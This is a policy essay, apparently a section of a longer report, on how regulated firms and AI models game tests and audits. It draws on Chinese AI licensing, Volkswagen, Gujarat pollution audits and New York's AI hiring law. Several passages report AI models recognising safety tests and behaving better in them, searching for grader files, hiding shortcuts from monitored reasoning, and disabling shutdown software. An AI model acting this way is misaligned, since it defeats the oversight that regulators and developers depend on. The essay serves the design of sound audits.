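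The developer's remark was a little too sweeping. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that Chinese authorities said they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in a three-month campaign. But policing online content is different from checking that a model still behaves as it did when it was tested. The standard leaves it to the company to retest a model after important updates. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* explains that the official registers list families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and updates generally don't show up. Companies don't have to register models they use only internally.

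The approved product may also be a model combined with a filter. Chinese companies commonly add a second program that classifies answers and replaces sensitive ones as they appear. Woo reports that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers. A safety licence for a downloadable model would therefore need to rest on tests of the model without its filter.

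### What the exam leaves out

Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values" and nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list does not include hacking, building weapons or loss of control over an AI system, though an examiner could perhaps count a bomb recipe as promoting terrorism.

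Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Woo that political content has always been the Party's top priority. Researchers outside China found that Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography than American ones, so the rules may have had some wider benefit. But Sheehan said users writing in English can more easily trick Chinese chatbots into giving dangerous information.

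In October 2026 a Chinese safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). A company could follow the standard closely without ever testing for either behaviour.

That matters more if companies do only the safety work they have to. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those models had results available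 by launch. The companies may have tested the rest privately.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Even a test that measures the right things fails if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used the car's speed, the engine's running time, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns in a laboratory test. When the readings matched a test, the car ran its full emission controls, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

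China's inspectors caught some electric-car makers by comparing vehicles in production with the approved design. That method would not have caught Volkswagen, because it sold the same cars that it submitted for testing. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, which it can do without special software. The clues could be an implausible story, an oddly convenient chance to misbehave, or a file that looks like part of a marking system.

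In June 2026 Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, published a comparison of Chinese and American models. It used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional scenario where something threatens its goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Opus, an American model, scored nearly 80% for evaluation awareness. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Chinese models had scored near zero a few months earlier.

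Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, not to a weaker tendency to game the test. If that is right, awareness of being tested will tend to rise as models become more capable, and tests will be least reliable for the models that governments most want to test. Developers have released stronger models since June.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The Next Web describes Kimi as having "adjusted its responses" in most cases, but Chow describes the score only as a measure of recognition. Better evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Hobbhahn (2025), head of the testing organisation Apollo Research. A model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they strengthened it. Hobbhahn also reported that models searched for files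 with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted.

The problem has already prevented at least one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned (inclined to act against its developers' intentions) because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. The paper also cites work in which researchers altered a model's internal signals and brought its behaviour closer to that in normal use. An examiner could not do this through a chat window, because it requires access to the model's internals.

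IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. A model that recognises a test could distort the first kind by hiding a dangerous skill and the second by behaving unusually well. Hiding a skill seems easier to uncover, because examiners can train the model further on the task and see whether its score jumps. They have no equally simple way to find out how a model would act if it didn't recognise the test.

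### Is the developer cheating, or only the model?

Volkswagen's engineers built the test mode deliberately. An AI developer could do the same by detecting the examiner's account and sending questions from that account to a more cautious model. That would be fraud, and investigators could look for the code and emails about it.

When a model games a test on its own, there may be no such code or emails. Training rewards a model for answers that score well, so a model that can work out which answers a grader will score highly tends to do better in training. The developer may sincerely believe the test results and pass them on to the government.

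Fines for false statements can't deter a developer that doesn't know its statement is false. The state would need to make the developer look for the problem, for example by requiring tests for evaluation awareness or by holding it liable for harm regardless of its exam results.

Some developers will fall between these cases. A company might notice that its model often mentions being tested, decide not to investigate, and submit the good results. A rule could require the company to report how often the model mentions being tested. But if a licence depended on a low number, the company would have a reason to make the model stop saying so.

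### What happened when Google penalised the visible sign

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which its penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

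Anyone who counted only the open admissions would have reported a large improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Suppose a state licensed only models whose reasoning mentioned taking shortcuts in fewer than 5% of tasks. One developer does not penalise these mentions in training, finds them in 10% of tasks and fails. Its competitor penalises them until they fall to 4% and passes, although its model takes just as many shortcuts. The rule would reward the competitor for making its model harder to monitor and give every other developer a reason to do the same.

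Chinese bus operators had to run their buses to meet the mileage rule, but a developer can produce clean written reasoning without improving the model's behaviour. Signs that a model is reasoning about oversight may also become harder to detect even if developers don't deliberately penalise them. OpenAI warns that metagaming, its term for reasoning about oversight from outside the task, may not stay readable as training continues.

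A regulator can still use a model's written reasoning to decide what to investigate. It could require developers to disclose whether they trained on that reasoning, and not reward them for having few admissions in it.

### Which rules can keep out providers that fail?

Some rules could be gamed even if every model behaved the same during testing as outside it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically which rules those are. In its model, the regulator sees only a product's outputs. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence whose value depends on test results. Ideally, every provider that meets the requirement would expect to earn back more than its fee, and every provider that doesn't would expect no profit and stay away.

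Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can achieve this only if every random mixture of failing products also counts as failing. (There is also a technical condition about borderline cases.) An example with two invented models shows that China's two limits on refusals break the rule about mixtures.

| | Forbidden questions refused | Acceptable questions refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 100% | 8% | fails |
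| Lax model | 92% | 0% | fails |
| Either one, chosen by coin toss | 96% | 4% | passes |

A company that owned both models could pass by tossing a coin to choose which one gives each answer, without improving either. The regulator can't prevent this by changing what the licences are worth. The expected value of any licence for the mixture is halfway between its values for the strict model and the lax one, so if the mixture can expect to earn back the entry fee, at least one of the failing models can too.

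It is debatable whether the coin-tossing company has cheated, since its customers get the error rates the rule allows. But someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep asking until the lax model replies, so the average error rate understates the danger.

The regulator could close the gap by treating all such mixtures as failures. In this example, the share of forbidden questions answered plus the share of acceptable questions refused could not exceed 5%. Both failing models and their mixture total 8%, so all three would fail. But an honest developer's model with 3% of each kind of error, which meets China's limits comfortably, would also fail, with a total of 6%. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists often force this choice between passing mixtures and failing acceptable models, because a provider that fails any item fails the whole list. They suggest using a single weighted score where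 possible.

In a simulation of the idea, a regulator banned three patterns of results, and a provider switched at random among three products that each produced one of them. The combined results matched none of the banned patterns, so a regulator that checked only for those three patterns granted a licence, while one that also banned every mixture of them refused it.

Singh and colleagues show how to build a suitable licence out of bets. The licence starts with the value of the entry fee, and each test answer multiplies it by

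1 + λ(h − τ).

Here h is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ is the required success rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which the provider chooses. If τ is 95% and λ is 0.5, a correct answer adds 2.5% to the licence's value and a wrong one removes 47.5%. On average, the licence gains 1.5% per question if the model is right 98% of the time, breaks even at 95%, and loses 1.5% at 92%. Only a provider that believes its model is above the standard has a reason to pay the fee.

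In an experiment with a related kind of licence, the regulator wanted to exclude image-recognition models that identified birds by their backgrounds. Entry cost 15, and a licence could be worth up to 250. Of the two models, the one that relied less on backgrounds reached the maximum, while the other never recovered its fee.

These results assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does for customers. A model that is right 98% of the time in tests but 85% in use would win its bets. The theorem can help a regulator reject a badly designed requirement, but a well-designed one would still need tests that the model can't recognise.

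### What American tests would decide

American testing began with lower stakes. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and did not let the institute block a release, so a company had less reason to game these tests than ones it needed to pass.

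In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would make much more depend on assessments. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favour.

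The waiting period would create a new notch, because officials would have to decide when a model was "much stronger". A developer might split one large improvement into several small ones, each just below the limit, or do less than its best to bring out the model's abilities in the test. Officials could counter the first tactic by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, so that small improvements added up. To counter the second, they would need evaluators who could try to raise the model's score themselves.

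Evaluators inside a lab could also see how a model behaves when it does real work for the company's engineers. This would be closer to measuring a Volkswagen's emissions on the road, since the tasks would be real and there would be fewer signs that the model was being evaluated. It would also cover models that a company uses internally before release, which China's registers leave out. If a model took shortcuts in 2% of its test tasks and 20% of its real ones, the evaluators would have good evidence that the test result was wrong, whether or not the developer knew.

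## Which ways of auditing have been shown to reduce false reporting?

Evaluators who work inside an AI lab could learn how its models behave, but this helps the public only if they report what they find. An auditor whose next contract depends on the audited firm has a reason not to. Economists have tested having someone else choose and pay the auditor, and the best evidence comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in western India.

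### Gujarat's pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat. A 1996 court order had required the state's most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

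The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. An audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the experiment, cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Auditors and factories said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

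The experiment covered all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. The researchers moved a random 233 to a new system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one as a control group. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Independent engineering colleges then back-checked the auditors by repeating a random 20% of their readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.

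In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Late that year, the colleges also back-checked some control factories without telling the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

### What the back-checks found

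Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that only 41% did. The auditors placed 73% of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found only 19%. Chinese electric cars also bunched at the range cutoffs, but because carmakers had changed the cars, not just the reported numbers as Gujarat's auditors had.

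Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings in the control group were within the limits, but auditors reported about 85% as within them. The new system reduced this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, eliminating roughly 80% of the false passes. Some auditors still altered their reports. Audit reports placed 39% of factories just under the dust limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

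Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two systems. They found that a firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. The same firms reported more truthfully when they had less to gain from lying, so better auditors did not cause the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, the treatment group also polluted less than the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because its waste water was cleaner. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few very dirty control factories account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions.

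Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator acted on them.

### Which part of the treatment worked?

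Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether random assignment would work without back-checks, or whether either would work without the higher fee.

There is some weaker evidence about the individual parts of the treatment. The pollution that auditors reported in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. That change was not randomised, so something else could have caused the jump, but no other cause is obvious. Auditors also reported more accurately at control factories when one of their clients in the control group had recently had a back-check.

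The bonus alone was probably too small to make auditors honest. The researchers estimated that taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. An auditor who invented readings and fell into the least accurate quarter would have earned 17,500 rupees less than the most accurate half, but would still have gained 8,500 rupees overall. In the first year, inventing readings didn't reduce an auditor's pay. Auditors may have been honest partly because they feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme. Back-checks made that fear reasonable. If each factory had a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who cheated at ten factories had an 89% chance of facing at least one.

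The changes also supported one another. Without back-checks, the higher fee would have given dishonest auditors extra profit. Back-checks would have been less effective if factories had kept choosing their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still have attracted clients.

The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, though they called these numbers far from definitive. They also warned that the effect might fade after two years if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors, and experience in China suggests this worry was reasonable.

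### Automatic air monitors in China

A regulator can also have a machine report the reading instead of a person. Chinese cities used to report their own air quality, and officials wanted as many "blue-sky days" (days with pollution below a set level) as possible. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined the daily figures from 2001 to 2010 and found that about half of the cities reported suspicious levels of PM10 (small airborne particles) around the cutoff, most often on days when a false figure was hardest to detect.

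The central government then introduced automatic monitoring stations. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported PM10 just before and just after the switch at 654 stations. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. Actual pollution can't have risen that much on the day of the switch, so the earlier reports must have been too low.

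For whole cities, the average rise in reported PM10 after automation was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), which covered 123 cities. That is about 30% of the average level after automation. Reported PM10 rose in more than 70% of the cities, though the increase was statistically significant in only 33. Under-reporting was therefore widespread, but the evidence against any single city is often weak. People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had kept them from protecting themselves.

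Automatic readings are harder to alter, but officials could still interfere with the air being sampled. City environmental bureaus operated the new stations at first. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) recounts that some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and that officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. The monitoring systems in China's subsidised electric vehicles have the same weakness, because the monitored party controls the equipment they are installed in.

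In 2016 the central government transferred the stations from the cities to six private firms, which it chose and paid. It divided the country into 12 lots and gave each firm two, spread over several provinces so that no firm would get too close to local officials. This resembled two parts of the Gujarat treatment.

After the reform, a city could no longer hire or fire the firm that measured its air, but it could still give that firm other government contracts. The probability that a city did so rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted, and promotion depended partly on environmental results.

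When a city signed such a contract, the pollution its stations reported fell, but satellite measurements showed no change. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against companies within 15 km of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that this collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities that signed contracts. The estimate is uncertain, partly because satellites measure ground-level pollution less precisely than stations do and partly because cities chose when to sign.

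The obvious remedy is to ban monitors from doing other business with the cities they monitor. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the central government may have avoided this because it would have discouraged firms from bidding. The same problem could arise in AI, where an evaluator that the state appointed and paid might still want a lab's consulting work, research funding or free computing time. If only a few evaluators were qualified, a ban would be more expensive for AI than for air monitoring, because each evaluator would have to give up some of its best customers.

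### Cleaner air on monitored days

Honest measurements can also mislead if the polluter knows when they will be taken. In the United States, many official monitors of airborne particles have operated only one day in six, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes before each year begins. A county that exceeds the national limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads.

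Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare air quality on monitored days with the five unmonitored days between them. From 2001 to 2013, particle pollution around 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was above 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when recent air had been clean.

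The timing makes an innocent explanation unlikely, since neither weather nor business follows a six-day cycle. Sites that measured pollution every day had no gap. When a monitor that ran every sixth day closed, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the days it used to run.

Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. Many issue public warnings on high-pollution days and ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. But that increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can't explain the whole gap. The gap also tended to be large in places with many wood-product factories, which pollute heavily and often run below capacity, so they could easily cut production for a day.

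More frequent monitoring appears to help a lot. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. Zou did find some gaming at such sites when they were far from a daily monitor. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 per site per year, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six. Moving the roughly 600 sites that measured one day in six to daily monitoring would have cost about $12 million a year.

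The Gujarat experiment had a similar weakness. Back-checks came without warning, but auditors arranged their own visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters at full power on the day of the audit. An AI lab that knew the week of its audit could likewise put its best staff on monitoring, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well during the test even if the lab does nothing to prepare.

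An AI lab can keep complete records of its training runs and of what its AI agents did, so auditors can check its past activity, which people who measure smoke cannot do. An auditor could choose past weeks at random and ask for their records. The lab would not have known which weeks to prepare for, but it would have to store the records in a way that prevented later editing.

### The audits New York City rarely saw

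New York City has tried mandatory audits of AI, with poor results. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the software treats people of different races and sexes. They must also post the results online and tell applicants about the software.

The audit compares how often the software selects people from each group. If it selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. In federal discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The city law requires the employer to publish the ratio but doesn't require it to reach any particular level.

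*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect, and found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only when the software replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, for example if its score counts for more than any other criterion. Each employer decides whether its own use of the software qualifies. An employer that said it gave the score the same weight as an interview would not need an audit, even if another company using identical software did.

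The paper calls this situation *null compliance*. A missing audit could mean that the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or doesn't use such software, and the city could not easily find out which. Enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants who had never heard about the software had no reason to complain.

An employer with a bad result also had good reasons not to publish it. The largest fine for a single violation was $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that cost far more. Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been mostly fair, or employers with worse results may have published nothing. We can't tell which from the published audits, and employers had also chosen and paid the auditors.

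In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff, in effect back-checking the regulator, looked at the same companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the reviews.

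According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Those were the most important cases to catch. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their post appeared on the blog of a firm that sells these audits.

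New York's main problem was that most employers never produced an audit, which better incentives for auditors would not have solved. The problem was milder in Gujarat, where around 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, even though the regulator could close them for this. The new system made no clear difference to that share. A state needs to know which firms owe an audit without relying on the firms to say so. This is easier for frontier AI because there are few large developers and a state can use revenue as a test, as California and New York already do.

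### How the AI audit rules compare

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

A requirement that auditors be independent can mean very little. New York City's law also required an independent auditor, meaning an expert with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but left the employer to hire and pay that expert. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Unless Illinois arranges otherwise, AI developers will probably hire their own auditors too.

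In October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

The table compares the Illinois law, Anthropic's bill and Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the labs with the other audit systems. Entries marked "probably" are based on the usual practice in audit markets.

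| System | Who appoints | Who pays | Who re-checks | Who sees the raw evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | Factory | Factory | Hardly anyone | Auditor, if it takes samples |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Engineering colleges | Auditor and colleges |
| China's air stations from 2016 | Central government | Central government | Researchers, by satellite | Private operator |
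| New York City, hiring software | Employer | Employer | City, mainly after complaints | Often only the software's vendor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Uncertain | Depends on the auditor's access |
| Anthropic's bill | Probably the developer, with no licence needed | Probably the developer | Uncertain | Depends on the evaluator's access |
| Amodei's proposal | For Congress to settle | For Congress to settle | For Congress to settle | Evaluators inside the lab |

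A licence would not guarantee honest evaluators, since every auditor in Gujarat had a certificate and the ordinary system still produced false reports. But the certificate gave auditors something to lose, which mattered once back-checks made exposure likely. A regulator that can't withdraw a licence needs another way to punish a dishonest evaluator. It could refuse to appoint the evaluator again, but only if it makes the appointments. The case against licensing is that it would shrink a small profession and might favour evaluators that already work for the big labs. That is a reasonable argument for doing without licences in the first few years, provided somebody re-checks the evaluators' work.

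The bill would also let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If an evaluator honestly reported a serious but less immediate danger, the developer might have little reason to change the model. In Gujarat, the factories that cleaned up were mostly those that faced serious penalties. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would override some state laws and so might end the Illinois audits, though Anthropic says it will rewrite the wording on state laws.

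Amodei's proposal would give evaluators the best access to raw evidence. New York's employers mostly rented their software from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors could usually inspect the model or its training data. An evaluator inside a lab could examine both. But an evaluator who works beside a lab's engineers for a year may come to share their views, or hope for a job there. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Who appoints and pays an evaluator therefore matters more when the evaluator works inside the lab.

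### What does not carry over to AI

A regulator of frontier AI would oversee only a handful of labs, compared with the hundreds of factories that Duflo and colleagues studied. With so few audits, a 20% back-check would be a weak deterrent. If there were five labs, each audited once a year, the regulator would re-check about one audit a year, and an evaluator with a single client would have an 80% chance of avoiding a re-check each year. The regulator should therefore re-check part of every audit, which would be feasible with so few firms. But it could not test the system by comparing large groups, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

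Qualified auditors of frontier models are also scarce. In Gujarat, by contrast, 42 audit firms worked in the first year and 34 in the second, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it needed. The engineering colleges could do the back-checks because they never audited these factories themselves. Even for hiring software, which is far simpler to test than a frontier model, three firms produced over half of the published audits in New York, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. If there were only three capable evaluators of frontier models, random assignment would be close to a fixed rota. Each evaluator would back-check competitors that would soon back-check it, so they might quickly learn to be lenient with one another.

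A regulator could reduce this risk by employing its own back-checkers. It would have to pay enough to compete with the labs, and could fund this through a levy on developers, much as the central pool paid the auditors in Gujarat. It should probably also appoint each evaluator for more than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and a frontier lab is much more complicated than a textile factory.

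The hardest problem is that there is no agreed instrument for measuring AI safety. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and standard procedures to measure the same pollutants at the same places. If an auditor reported 140 milligrams of dust and a back-checker found 300, the auditor had probably lied or done careless work. But if one evaluator finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon in 2% of attempts and another finds 20%, both reports could be honest, because the second evaluator may have been better at getting round the model's refusals.

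Paying AI evaluators for accuracy is risky. The bonus in Gujarat rewarded auditors for agreeing with the back-check. If the state paid AI evaluators the same way, they would have a reason to run the most conventional test, because a second evaluator would be most likely to reproduce its result. An evaluator who found a danger that everyone else had missed would look inaccurate and earn less.

A back-check would work much better on the factual parts of an audit. A second team could establish whether the lab ran the tests it reported and whether customers were using the version of the model that was tested. It could also rerun the first evaluator's test with the same questions and settings to see whether the score was roughly the same. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be fairly safe here, since there is a right answer and originality doesn't help. A state could pay evaluators a flat fee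 to search for unknown dangers, and perhaps a bonus for each serious problem that a second team confirmed. The bonus would reward them for finding problems, though some would exaggerate small ones.

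## When do clawbacks recover money or deter cheating?

Exposing a firm's false report does little good if the firm keeps the money it gained. A clawback is a rule that lets the state take back a benefit it has already paid if the firm turns out not to have met the condition for it. Governments use clawbacks to recover public money and to discourage cheating, but a state can recover money fairly well from the firms it catches and still deter very few firms from cheating.

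### How likely must detection be?

Suppose a firm falsely claims a benefit worth S. The state catches it with probability p, and the firm must then repay S and pay a fine of f times S. If nobody catches it, it keeps S. Its expected gain is

(1 − p)S − p × fS = S × [1 − p(1 + f)].

Cheating is therefore profitable unless p is at least 1/(1 + f). If a caught firm only has to repay, f is zero and the state must catch every cheat, because a firm that returns what it took is no worse off than one that never tried. China fined bus makers 50% on top of repayment, which lowers the necessary detection rate to two thirds. Under triple repayment, f is 2 and a rate of one third is enough.

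Polinsky and Shavell (1998) similarly argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award damages greater than the harm only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

The formula leaves out the cost of faking the claim, g, and the value of future benefits that a caught firm loses, V. With both included, cheating pays unless p is at least

(S − g) / [(1 + f)S + V].

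In the last column of the table, faking costs a tenth of S and a caught firm loses future benefits worth twice S.

| What a caught firm pays | Detection rate needed, penalty alone | With faking cost and exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment only | 100% | 30% |
| Repayment plus 20% | 83% | 28% |
| Repayment plus 50% (China, 2016) | 67% | 26% |
| Double repayment | 50% | 23% |
| Triple repayment | 33% | 18% |

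The ordinary American tax penalty for negligence or a substantial underpayment is 20%. A lab that stretched the definition of safety research too far would probably face that penalty, so the IRS would have to catch five in six such labs to deter them. These detection rates apply to a firm like Gemsea, which would otherwise have claimed nothing. A lower rate would deter a firm that could do the real work for less than S, because it could also make a profit honestly.

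Exclusion from future benefits makes a large difference in the table, and the state doesn't have to collect anything to impose it. But it works only on firms that expect to keep claiming, since a company that plans to take the money and close has no future benefits to lose.

Such a company may not be able to pay a fine either. If it falsely claims $10 million and has $2 million left when a court rules against it, it can lose only $2 million. Cheating would then be profitable even if the state were certain to catch it.

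### Why the recovery rate is not the detection rate

Fraud by American ambulance companies shows how far the two rates can differ. Between 2003 and 2017 Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, spent $7.7 billion on routine ambulance rides for dialysis patients, many of whom could have travelled another way. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. Only 44 of them, or 3.8%, faced a civil lawsuit. In the 27 prosecutions for which the researchers could trace payments, the government had recovered 51% of what the defendants owed.

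The share of stolen money that a state recovers equals the detection rate, times the penalty as a multiple of the amount stolen, times the share of penalties it collects. A state that catches one cheat in ten and collects triple repayment from each recovers 30% of what it lost. A state that catches half of them but demands only repayment, and collects a fifth of it, recovers 10%, even though its detection rate is five times as high.

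Cheating pays on average if the state recovers less in total, including fines, than the cheats stole, unless they lose enough in other ways. By March 2017, China had recovered 2.3 billion yuan of an estimated 10 billion stolen. Even if it also collected 50% fines on the recovered amount, the total would be 3.45 billion, about a third of the fraud.

### Whistleblowers and triple damages

Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War to deal with dishonest government contractors. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes triple damages plus penalties. The law counts reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge, so a firm can't protect itself by refusing to check whether its claims are true.

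A private person who knows of a fraud can hire a lawyer and sue on the government's behalf. The government may join the case, and a successful whistleblower typically gets 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such suits raise p in the formula, because employees often know things that an outside auditor would miss.

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that settlements and judgments totaled more than $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, the most in any year. More than $5.3 billion came from lawsuits by whistleblowers, who filed a record 1,297 new ones that year. Not all of this money has reached the Treasury. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* reports that the total includes judgments under appeal, including one for $1.6 billion against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary.

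About $5.7 billion of the total concerned health care. *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (Leder-Luis, 2026) estimates that federal health programmes probably lose at least $100 billion a year to fraud. Leder-Luis is an economist on leave to a White House anti-fraud task force, and nobody can measure undetected fraud precisely. Even if the true loss were a quarter of that estimate, it would far exceed recoveries, and cheating would be profitable on average.

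*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud* (Leder-Luis, 2023) studied four groups of successful whistleblower cases against hospitals and other medical firms. It compared Medicare spending on the treatments named in the lawsuits with spending on similar treatments that the lawsuits did not affect. Settlements of $1.9 billion reduced spending by an estimated $18.9 billion over five years.

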